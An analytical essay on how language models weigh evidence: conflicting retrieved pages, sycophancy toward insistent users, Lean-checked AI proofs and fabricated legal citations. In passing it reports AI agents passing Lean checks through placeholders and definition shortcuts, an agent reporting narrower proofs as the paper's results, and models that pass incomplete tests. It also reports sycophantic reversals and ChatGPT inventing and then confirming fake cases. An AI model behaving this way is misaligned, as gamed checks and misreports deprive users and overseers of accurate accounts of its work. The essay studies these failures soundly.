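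Altering a page can show whether an answer depends on it, as in the tests of medical citations. Whether the model had good reason to follow the page is a separate question. GPT-4o was right to replace its own answer with 30 mg and to reject 300 mg. But it also accepted 45 mg and rejected 12 mg, even though 12 mg is closer to its original answer.

### Pages with altered facts

The example comes from *ClashEval*. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) put 1,294 questions to six models, first without a document and then with a relevant page. The 249 questions about drug doses came from UpToDate, a reference website that many doctors use. For these, the researchers made ten altered versions of each page, multiplying the correct dose by a different factor between 0.1 and 10 in each. For questions about people, they changed the name slightly, significantly or comically, with one comical change turning the tennis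 player Sandy Gumulya into Sandy Bubbleyumya.

When its own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and kept its own 33% of the time. Claude Opus gave the document's answer 31% of the time and kept its own 59% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models followed the document about 90% of the time. Claude Opus therefore rejected more of the wrong documents than GPT-4o did, and accepted about as many of the correct ones.

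Every model that Wu and colleagues examined in detail followed a page less often when its figure was further from the truth, and when the model had given its own answer a higher probability. On the subject where confidence had the strongest effect, each extra 10 percentage points of it reduced the rate of following by about 4.5 points. GPT-4 kept to its memory more when the prompt invited it to use its judgement than when the prompt told it to follow the page strictly. The researchers included far more errors than a normal search would return, so these percentages are not the rates at which chatbots repeat false pages in ordinary use.

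### What a good weigher of evidence would do

Suppose a model has learned that the maximum dose of some drug is 20 mg, and a document gives it as 30 mg. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one of them must be right, and that the model is justified in giving 20 mg a probability of 0.7 and 30 mg a probability of 0.3. Documents from this source are right 80% of the time. The document therefore had an 80% chance of giving 30 mg if that is the true dose, and a 20% chance if the true dose is 20 mg. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability of 30 mg as

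(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63

so the model should switch to the document's answer. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the result is 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39. The model should then keep its own answer, but with a confidence of 0.61 instead of 0.7.

With two possible answers, the model should switch whenever the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer, here 70%. An implausible dose needs a much more reliable source. If the model gave 300 mg a probability of only 1%, a source that is right 80% of the time would raise it to about 4%. So a model that weighed evidence well would also follow a page less often when the page's figure was implausible or when the model was confident in its own. It might even accept 45 mg from a good reference work, as a nurse might accept a misprint.

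The calculation needs a figure for how often such documents are right, which a single document can't supply. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) show why a fixed rule can't replace that figure. They give a right answer one point, a wrong answer minus one, and declining to answer zero. If the documents are right 80% of the time, always following them scores 0.6 on average, while a memory that is right 70% of the time scores 0.4. If the documents are right only 60% of the time, following them scores 0.2, below the memory's 0.4. Always following the documents and always following memory are each the worse choice in one of these two cases.

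Some systems try to avoid choosing a rule by giving a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham and Tran prove that a measure of disagreement that treats both sides alike cannot show which side is wrong. They tested one such system, AdaCAD, with false documents, and it gave them an average weight of 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on questions it could not. On the questions that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, could answer alone, the unmodified model given a false document answered 20% wrongly and mostly declined the rest. With AdaCAD, it answered 70% wrongly.

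Even without such a system, models made little use of what they knew. Given a false document, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 12% of the questions it could answer without the document, and the larger Qwen3.5-35B only 8%. Pham and Tran then had each model write notes on what it already knew about the facts in the document before answering. With the notes, Llama answered 32% of these questions correctly and Qwen 67%. The models still had the knowledge in their weights, but the document had kept much of it out of their answers.

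*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single document in at least 94% of cases, and that their certainty about their own answers made little difference. The ClashEval results differ, perhaps because that study used a different kind of document and a different prompt. *Three Regimes* also reports earlier work in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, led six models to disregard their learned answers in over 60% of cases.

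### Who wrote the page

Weighing evidence well also requires noticing signs of a source's reliability. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected controversial questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages that gave opposite answers. They showed models one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and counted how often the models gave each paragraph's answer. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or making its tone more objective had little effect, and sometimes made models less likely to give its answer. Starting the paragraph with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, made them substantially more likely to do so.

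A paragraph must be relevant to count as evidence, but a sentence saying that it is relevant doesn't make it support an answer any better. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models sided with. However, they left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little except the wording to judge by. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) points out that they studied which evidence convinces models but not whether its source matters.

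In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about where something is or which version is current. Each scenario included how often each observer's earlier reports had been right. They asked which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which report the model supported. They then swapped the records and changed nothing else. A model that always supported the observer with the better record would change its choice every time, which counts as an effect of 100 percentage points. They also measured how much it mattered whether several reports came from separate observations or from the same one.

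| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

All six models could tell which observer had the better record, but they differed widely in whether this affected their choice. GPT-5.4 did respond to evidence, but it relied on independence instead of the record. Someone weighing evidence well would consider both, as the example of the three guidebooks shows. GPT-6 Sol may have had little room to respond to independence because the records almost always settled its choice. Qwen3.8-27B used neither and responded mainly to the times of the reported events.

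These scenarios have no single right answer, so the effects show what influenced a model, not how accurate it was. When a trusted record settled the question, all six models got at least 96% right. Their responses also depended on the prompt. For two Qwen models with 27 billion weights, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence increased the effect of the observers' records by 39 and 47 points, compared with a structured list of the same evidence. Naming a prestigious source did not help to plant falsehoods in training, but a record of past accuracy in the context window is a much clearer signal, and some current models use it.

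### How confidence changes with evidence

By Bayes' theorem, evidence for an answer should raise a model's confidence in it, evidence against it should lower that confidence, and irrelevant text should leave it unchanged. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked two older OpenAI models for an answer and a confidence level. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

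| Text given with the question | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% |
| Good evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Good evidence plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Evidence altered to conflict with the truth | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Evidence for a different question | 86.1% | 70% |

Good evidence raised both confidence and accuracy. Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's confidence about as much as conflicting evidence did, although it gave no reason for doubt. When Kim and colleagues took the irrelevant text from a different field, the results moved back towards those without evidence, so the models seem to have had most trouble with irrelevant text that looked as if it might be relevant.

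GPT-3.5 handled conflicting evidence worse. On school maths problems, false reasoning raised its confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. Both models also stated higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post, but their answers were sometimes less accurate. In these tests, the more reputable evidence also contained the right answer, so the loss of accuracy did not come from trusting a false source.

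Kim and colleagues conclude that the models only partly follow Bayesian principles. Their evidence is weaker for conflicting documents than for irrelevant ones, because they averaged each model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. Suppose a model answered 20 mg with a probability of 0.7, then answered 30 mg with a probability of 0.8 after reading a conflicting document. It would have lowered its confidence in 20 mg, but its stated confidence would have risen. A better test would ask the model for the probability of the same answer before and after it saw the evidence.

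### Users who insist

A user is also a source, and his objection is evidence if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a model gives a dose of 30 mg and the user replies that he doesn't think that is right. If users object to half of the model's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, a model that was 90% confident should now be about 64% confident, since (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64, and should keep its answer. If it was only 70% confident, its confidence should fall to about 32%, so it should reconsider. If he then repeats himself without giving a reason, its confidence should hardly change, because someone who has objected once will probably do so again whether or not he is right.

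Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with users at the expense of the truth. The best-known measurements come from SycEval, a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that models gave in to users in 58.2% of SycEval's cases and changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. The 58.2% figure overstates the harm because it includes changes from wrong answers to right ones.

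Several current models are much harder to sway. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) uses problems in statics, the study of forces in structures such as bridges. A student presents correct work and insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. Some failures were probably due to the difficulty of the problems rather than sycophancy. On problems they had solved without the student, the proprietary models rejected the correct work 12.4% of the time, with rates from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

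The form of the objection also matters. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had eleven models judge short moral stories, then repeated each conversation with and without a line of pushback. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so this comparison isolates the effect of the pushback. When the user asserted the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pushback. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the difference was under 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the differences were 13 and 22 points, respectively. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score would be misleading.

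Both kinds of pressure had an effect nearly 40 points larger when a model's earlier verdicts were mixed than when they were all the same. Bayes' theorem partly predicts this, since an objection should matter more to someone who is unsure. But some models changed verdicts they had given 21 times out of 21.

A false suggestion can mislead a model more when it comes with a supporting argument. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong answer to a probability exercise, with a justification written by another model, reduced performance by 34% on average. Two other ways of presenting a wrong answer reduced it by 11% and 7%. Here the model failed to detect that the argument was bad, although a model that responds to arguments may be more open to reason than one that responds to bare insistence.

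### What training for approval contributes

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human comparisons which found that raters are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. If raters choose the agreeable response 60% of the time, the reward model's formula scores it about 0.41 higher. Training can greatly amplify this preference. In one common setup, it multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in scores and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. If β is 0.1 and the model began with even odds, it gives the agreeable response about 98% of the time after training.

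*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops an explanation of this kind, but sycophancy may begin earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. After training on example prompts and responses, but before any training on preferences, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

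The results depend on what counts as sycophancy. On medical and maths questions, all three models dropped right answers under pressure most often right after pretraining (59% to 78%) and less often once fully trained (43% to 68%). On questions of opinion, later training made them agree with users more. In OLMo 3, for example, agreement rose from 72% to 94%.

Models may learn to concede from conversations in their training text in which people politely back down, but these experiments did not test this. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than users' preferences do. Their finding applies to models with 3 to 8 billion weights, trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Optimising a much larger model heavily for users' approval might still make it more sycophantic.

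### Whether a claim that yields can answer to evidence

For a claim to answer to evidence, evidence must affect whether the speaker makes it, and other things should make little difference. Without the second condition, a model that gives in to everyone would qualify, because good objections would move it as well as bad ones. Similarly, a thermometer whose reading changed when someone shouted at it might still respond to temperature, but a nurse could not learn much from a change in its reading.

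Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user objects to every one without giving a reason. If the model drops half of its wrong answers but only a tenth of its right ones, it keeps 72 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 88% of the answers it keeps are right. If it drops 60% of both, 80% of the answers it keeps are still right, so the user learns nothing about whether an answer is right from the model keeping it. If it drops half of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones, only 76% of the answers it keeps are right, and the user would have been better off not objecting.

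Huang and Zhang found examples of both extremes. On an arithmetic task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than right ones when a user asserted the opposite without giving an argument. It mostly did this by redoing the calculation, and under most of the polite objections, at least 85% of the replies that showed this work ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without any visible calculation and gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, so its revised answers depended mostly on the user, whereas Sonnet's depended on the sum. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested factual questions and found that challenges without arguments made right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones, perhaps because a model cannot recalculate a fact it never learned.

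A model may have had grounds for its first answer even if it later gives in. A witness may know that the car was red and still say "perhaps" after an hour of hostile questioning. A reliabilist can assess the first answer by the process that produced it, regardless of what happens later. On Nozick's account, the concession matters more if it reflects a loss of belief, because someone who knows something would still believe it in similar situations, and a conversation with an insistent user is a similar situation. A model can also have good reason to yield. If a pharmacist mistakenly tells a model that its dose is wrong, even a model that weighs evidence well might abandon its true answer, because the pharmacist's word is a defeater, although a misleading one.

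A revision can also be correct by accident. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' estimates with those that Bayes' theorem gives, found that social pressure increased the error of models that already revised their estimates too much, but often reduced the error of models that revised them too little. A model in the second group might therefore reach exactly the estimate that the evidence supports by deferring to the user.

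Training models only to resist users is therefore a poor remedy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested models separately on unsupported objections and on objections backed by genuine evidence. Methods that made models yield less to unsupported objections often made them less willing to accept well-supported ones, and the two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network. Attempts to separate the behaviours by adjusting the model's internal activity brought modest improvements on one test, and these improvements varied from model to model.

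## A proof checked by computer

A model that redoes a sum when a user objects is still checking its own work, but in mathematics a separate program can do the checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI also published Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Readers can judge the other main results only from the manuscripts and what they know about the model.

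### Withdrawals and confirmations

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals.

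Confirming a result takes longer than withdrawing one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs that Lean has not checked. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release warned that its involvement does not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

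### What Lean checks

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 7, for example, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so constructing such an expression proves the statement. A small program called the kernel works out the type of a proposed proof and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. If a proof depends on a step with the wrong sign, the types don't match, and the kernel rejects it. The check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how confident the accompanying text sounds.

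An author can still get Lean to accept something that proves nothing. The placeholder "sorry" tells Lean to assume a step without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs because they relied on this placeholder. Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, which exposes the placeholder and any other added assumption. Shortcuts in definitions are harder to spot. If an author defines "prime" so that every number counts as prime, it is easy to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and the list of axioms looks normal. In a group of AI agents working together, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

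### Whether the formal statement is the right one

*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel checks proofs, not statements. Someone still has to make sure the formal statement means the same as the informal claim. For example, "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is provable because no even prime is greater than 2. A formal version of a deep theorem can be true for the same trivial reason if its author included conditions that nothing satisfies.

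OpenAI acknowledges a mismatch between one manuscript in its release and the Lean version. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manuscript requires a simplicial complex to be two-dimensional, meaning built from points, edges and triangles, but the Lean version omits this requirement. How much this matters depends on the claim. A theorem about all simplicial complexes also covers the two-dimensional ones, but a proof that some complex has a given property does not show that a two-dimensional one has it.

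Mistakes of this kind are common even when people do the translating. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 papers whose main statements were formalised and reviewed by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the work and found mistakes in the formal versions of 11 papers. For another seven papers, the formalisation was faithful but the printed theorem was false because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

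Checking a theorem's statement involves much less reading than checking its proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) examines ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 MB, 379 times as much as the statements. But the statements came with 218 definitions, many of which replaced standard ones in Lean's mathematical library, so a reader had to compare each of these with its usual meaning. OpenAI's files recorded that an AI agent had reviewed the work. One of the ten results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, was still in dispute four weeks later, although its statement is only 223 lines long.

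Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine could settle such questions even in principle. A mechanical check that a formal statement matches an informal question would need a formal version of the question, and checking that this version was faithful would raise the same problem again. This shows that no proof can establish the match, but it leaves open whether a model can judge it fallibly, as human readers do. The models that examined the *Annals* statements caught mistakes that the human reviewers had missed.

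It is hard to say how well current models judge whether a formal statement matches an informal one. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 such pairs from real Lean projects, 110 of which did not match. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% correctly, while always answering "no match" would have scored 56%. However, GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, produced the answer key, and a person decided only the cases in which its answer was uncertain. The score therefore partly measures agreement between two models from the same company.

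### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

Even if the formal statement is faithful, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem but did not check the original proof.

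They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, the company announced that its model had solved a famous problem about these equations, and published a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore have good reason to accept the theorem and still need to check the lemma before using it.

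### Checked and unchecked results from one model

Suppose this mathematician wants to build on two results from the October release, only one of which has a Lean proof. For the checked result, she needs to read the formal statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof uses no placeholder or unusual axiom. If she finds no problem, the model's track record hardly matters. For the unchecked result, she has to follow the whole argument herself or rely on that track record.

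It is uncertain how reliably models produce correct proofs. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians gave models ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, of which two held up under expert review. The model behind the October release is presumably much better, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well.

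The proofs that pass in Lean also give her reason to trust the other results less. Suppose 10 in every 100 main results are wrong, and none of the wrong ones is among the 42 with a Lean proof. All 10 are then among the other 58, so about 17% of the unchecked results are wrong. The increase from 10% could be smaller, because OpenAI may not have tried to formalise every result, and Lean's library lacks some of the theory that proofs need.

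She could ask another model for a second opinion, but the answer would be weak evidence. A mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of OpenAI's latest results, and it called a high-profile one "a serious hallucination" (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). Models also find fault with correct work, as they did with the students' statics problems. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) argues that a criticism is evidence of a defect only once someone has tested it against the manuscript.

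### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers began to debate computer proof after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, and a computer spent over a thousand hours on them, doing far more checking than any person could do by hand.

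Thomas Tymoczko argued in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians count as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can read through it and see that it works. Nobody can do this with the four-colour proof, so mathematicians accept a key step because they believe that the computer is reliable. That belief rests on experience of computers, and in Tymoczko's view their knowledge of the theorem therefore does too. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Appealing to a computer has the same form, though people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon.

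Tyler Burge, who defended a default right to believe what others say, replied in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). He held that someone who learns a theorem from a computer can still know it a priori, without evidence from experience. She needs her eyes to read the result, but what she sees isn't her evidence for the theorem, just as what a student hears in a geometry lecture isn't his. She can also rely on the computer without first collecting evidence about computers, unless she has reason to doubt it. The disagreement is over whether her justification includes the machine's reliability as a premise or only requires that the machine be reliable.

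Both views favour the checked results. For Tymoczko, the evidence that Lean's kernel is reliable is much stronger than the evidence that the model is. For Burge, the three withdrawn manuscripts are a reason to doubt the other unchecked ones, while the mistakes in formal statements are a reason to check the statements but not to doubt the kernel. OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is closer to "Simon says". In late October the company announced that its model had proved that the theory exists, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

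Checking a proof in Lean doesn't make it surveyable. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 projects from OpenAI's Lean collection and found that 40% of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library. Intermediate claims in a human proof usually help the reader see why the result holds, but many of those in OpenAI's collection served no purpose. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes trustworthy because people read, doubt, simplify and reuse it. They underrated what a kernel can establish, but their argument explains why people still need to work through the results. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, five mathematicians published a shorter version the same day, which they had checked themselves, and others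 soon accepted the result.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's "Grounds for Trust" (2018) offers an answer for computer simulations, which are also too long to survey. Their computational reliabilism holds that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation reliably produces trustworthy ones, even if nobody can follow every step. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: methods for verifying and validating the program, checks that the results survive small changes in the model, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

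Lean's kernel does well on these criteria. People have inspected its code, independent kernels can recheck its proofs, and it has a long record of use. The model's unchecked manuscripts do much worse, with a short record that already includes three withdrawals. But the kernel is only one part of the process that leads from an informal question to a checked answer. Before the models audited them, 39 of the 50 *Annals* statements (78%) were free of formalisation mistakes. Even a perfect kernel would not have caught the mistakes in the other 11. The generality problem therefore returns, because how reliable the process is depends on whether it is described as "checking a Lean proof" or "answering a question with the help of Lean".

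### Correction while the answer can still change

Like retrieval, running a program can give a model's answers live answerability, because the result can still change them. A live route is not enough for correction, however, because a system may receive the relevant information and do nothing with it. Reynolds lists five conditions that a system must meet to correct a new error:

1. Access to the target: the relevant fact reaches the system.
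2. Detectability: the system can register a discrepancy by comparing its answer with some standard.
3. An independent check: the check does not simply repeat the error.
4. Attribution: the discrepancy is specific enough to guide a response.
5. Uptake: the system can change its answer for the better in time.

Suppose a model writes a program that counts the days between two dates and treats every fourth year as a leap year. For 1 January 1900 to 1 January 2000, it returns 36,525, but the right answer is 36,524 because 1900 was not a leap year. The model tests the program against the right answer, and the test fails.

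Running the code gives the system access to what the program does, and the comparison with 36,524 makes the error detectable. The check is independent if the expected figure comes from an astronomical almanac. If the model calculated that figure with the same wrong rule, the test would also contain 36,525, and the program would pass. A message that gives the dates and both figures shows that the program counted one extra day in that century, which is much more useful for attribution than "test failed". Uptake requires the model to add the missing rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. If it changed the expected figure to 36,525 instead, the test would pass and the program would still be wrong. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when its readings drift, but the people in charge ignore every alert. This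 arrangement meets the first four conditions but not the fifth.

Lean can play the same role for a proof. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise the paper, which had already been through several independent AI reviews. A day later, work on the formalisation revealed gaps that the reviews had missed in two of the arguments. The model repaired both the arguments and their Lean versions. Here Lean's check was independent of the model's informal reasoning in a way that more reviews by similar models were not. However, Lean does not meet the first condition for mistakes in the formal statement, because its kernel never receives the informal question.

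### What independence is worth

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user accepts only those that pass a checker. A checker that shares many of the model's errors passes 15 of the wrong answers and all 80 right ones, so 15 of the 95 accepted answers are wrong. A second, independent checker passes 2 wrong answers and 76 right ones.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
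|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Shares the model's errors | 15 | 80 | 15.8% |
| Independent | 2 | 76 | 2.6% |
| Independent, but no more accurate than the checker that shares errors | 3 | 68 | 4.2% |

The independent checker rejects only four right answers while removing 18 wrong ones. It also judges 94 answers correctly, compared with the other checker's 85, so independence may not explain the whole improvement. The last row isolates the effect of independence by using a checker that also judges 85 answers correctly, but makes mistakes on 15% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. The wrong share of accepted answers still falls to 4.2%, although the user loses 12 right answers.

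Reynolds therefore proposes measuring the share of the model's errors that a checker repeats, which here is 75% for the first checker and 10% for the second. He also counts how often the checker rejects right answers. A checker from another company may not be independent, since the two models may have learned the same mistakes from the same websites.

### After training against a checker

Developers also use checkers during training to reward correct answers. A wrong answer can then change the model's weights, so the training process may meet all five conditions for errors the checker can detect. It can't correct errors the checker misses, and a model may learn to pass incomplete tests without solving the problem.

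When training ends, the model keeps what it has learned, but its answers are no longer checked. A model trained on date calculations will probably make fewer mistakes with leap years, but when it answers a user's question from its weights, nothing compares the answer with a calendar. Reynolds concludes that such training can strengthen derivative answerability, which comes from past corrections, without making that answerability live. The same applies to the unchecked manuscripts. If OpenAI rewarded its model for proofs that passed in Lean, the model's proofs may be right more often, but no checker has examined the manuscript a mathematician is reading.

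### Gains and failures with tools

A deployed model that is given a proof checker can again correct its assertions against evidence as it works, and some of the gains are large. By 2 October 2026, the most successful system on the *Annals* collection, Axiom Prover, had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that check statistics papers with Lean. In three published papers, the agents found every error listed in the later corrections, at the step named there, and some problems the corrections did not mention. The tests covered only seven papers, too few to estimate an error rate.

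*KAPPA* also tested the same model as a single agent with Lean. The agent found the published errors too, but it missed problems in the longest paper and assumed some inputs without saying so. It also proved statements narrower than the paper's and reported the paper's results as proved. This amounts to a wrong tool call, because Lean worked correctly but the agent had given it different statements to check.

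A model can also call the right tool and ignore the result, as GPT-5-nano often did with the link checker in Rao and colleagues' tests. Reynolds expects tools to help only when the model calls the right one and uses what it returns. To test this, he proposes giving a medical system a search tool and a measuring instrument separately. He expects search to help mainly with questions about guidelines, and the instrument with questions about a particular patient's condition.

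## Court cases that ChatGPT invented

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers responded with a filing that cited several court decisions in his favour, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. ChatGPT had invented that decision and five others. When Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had done the research, asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT answered yes. The version he used could not search the web, so it produced both the citation and the confirmation without looking anything up.

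Language models invent court citations for much the same reasons that they invent birthdays. But lawyers depend on citations, while few people depend on a stranger's birthday, so invented citations are a good test of what a speaker owes the people who believe her.

### The filing and its aftermath

The judge, Kevin Castel, set out the facts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true. LoDuca had checked it for style but had read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points the filing cited them for. The court then demanded copies, and the two lawyers submitted excerpts.

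The text of *Varghese* starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight from Bangkok. It cites other decisions that don't exist either. Its reference number belongs to a different case.

Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which their firm was jointly liable. He also ordered them to write to every judge named as an author in the six invented opinions, according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting the story to deter other lawyers from making the same mistake, and called that expectation naive.

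Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher and law lecturer, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material in filings. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), it held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026) reports a total of 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The database grew by about five cases a day in 2026. Charlotin leaves out fake citations that no court has connected with AI, but he includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing parties checking citations more carefully.

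Legal research tools that retrieve real case law still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

### Candidate norms of assertion

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can assert anything. The norms they have proposed for assertion apply to the lawyers either way, and to ChatGPT if its answers were assertions.

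The simplest proposal is that a speaker should assert only what is true. The best evidence for it is that we expect people to take back a statement that turns out to be false, however good their reasons for it were. Matthew Weiner, who defended this truth norm in 2005, also pointed to predictions. An experienced naval captain who says that the enemy will wait until nightfall to attack may not know this, but if he turns out to be right, nobody can complain that he said it.

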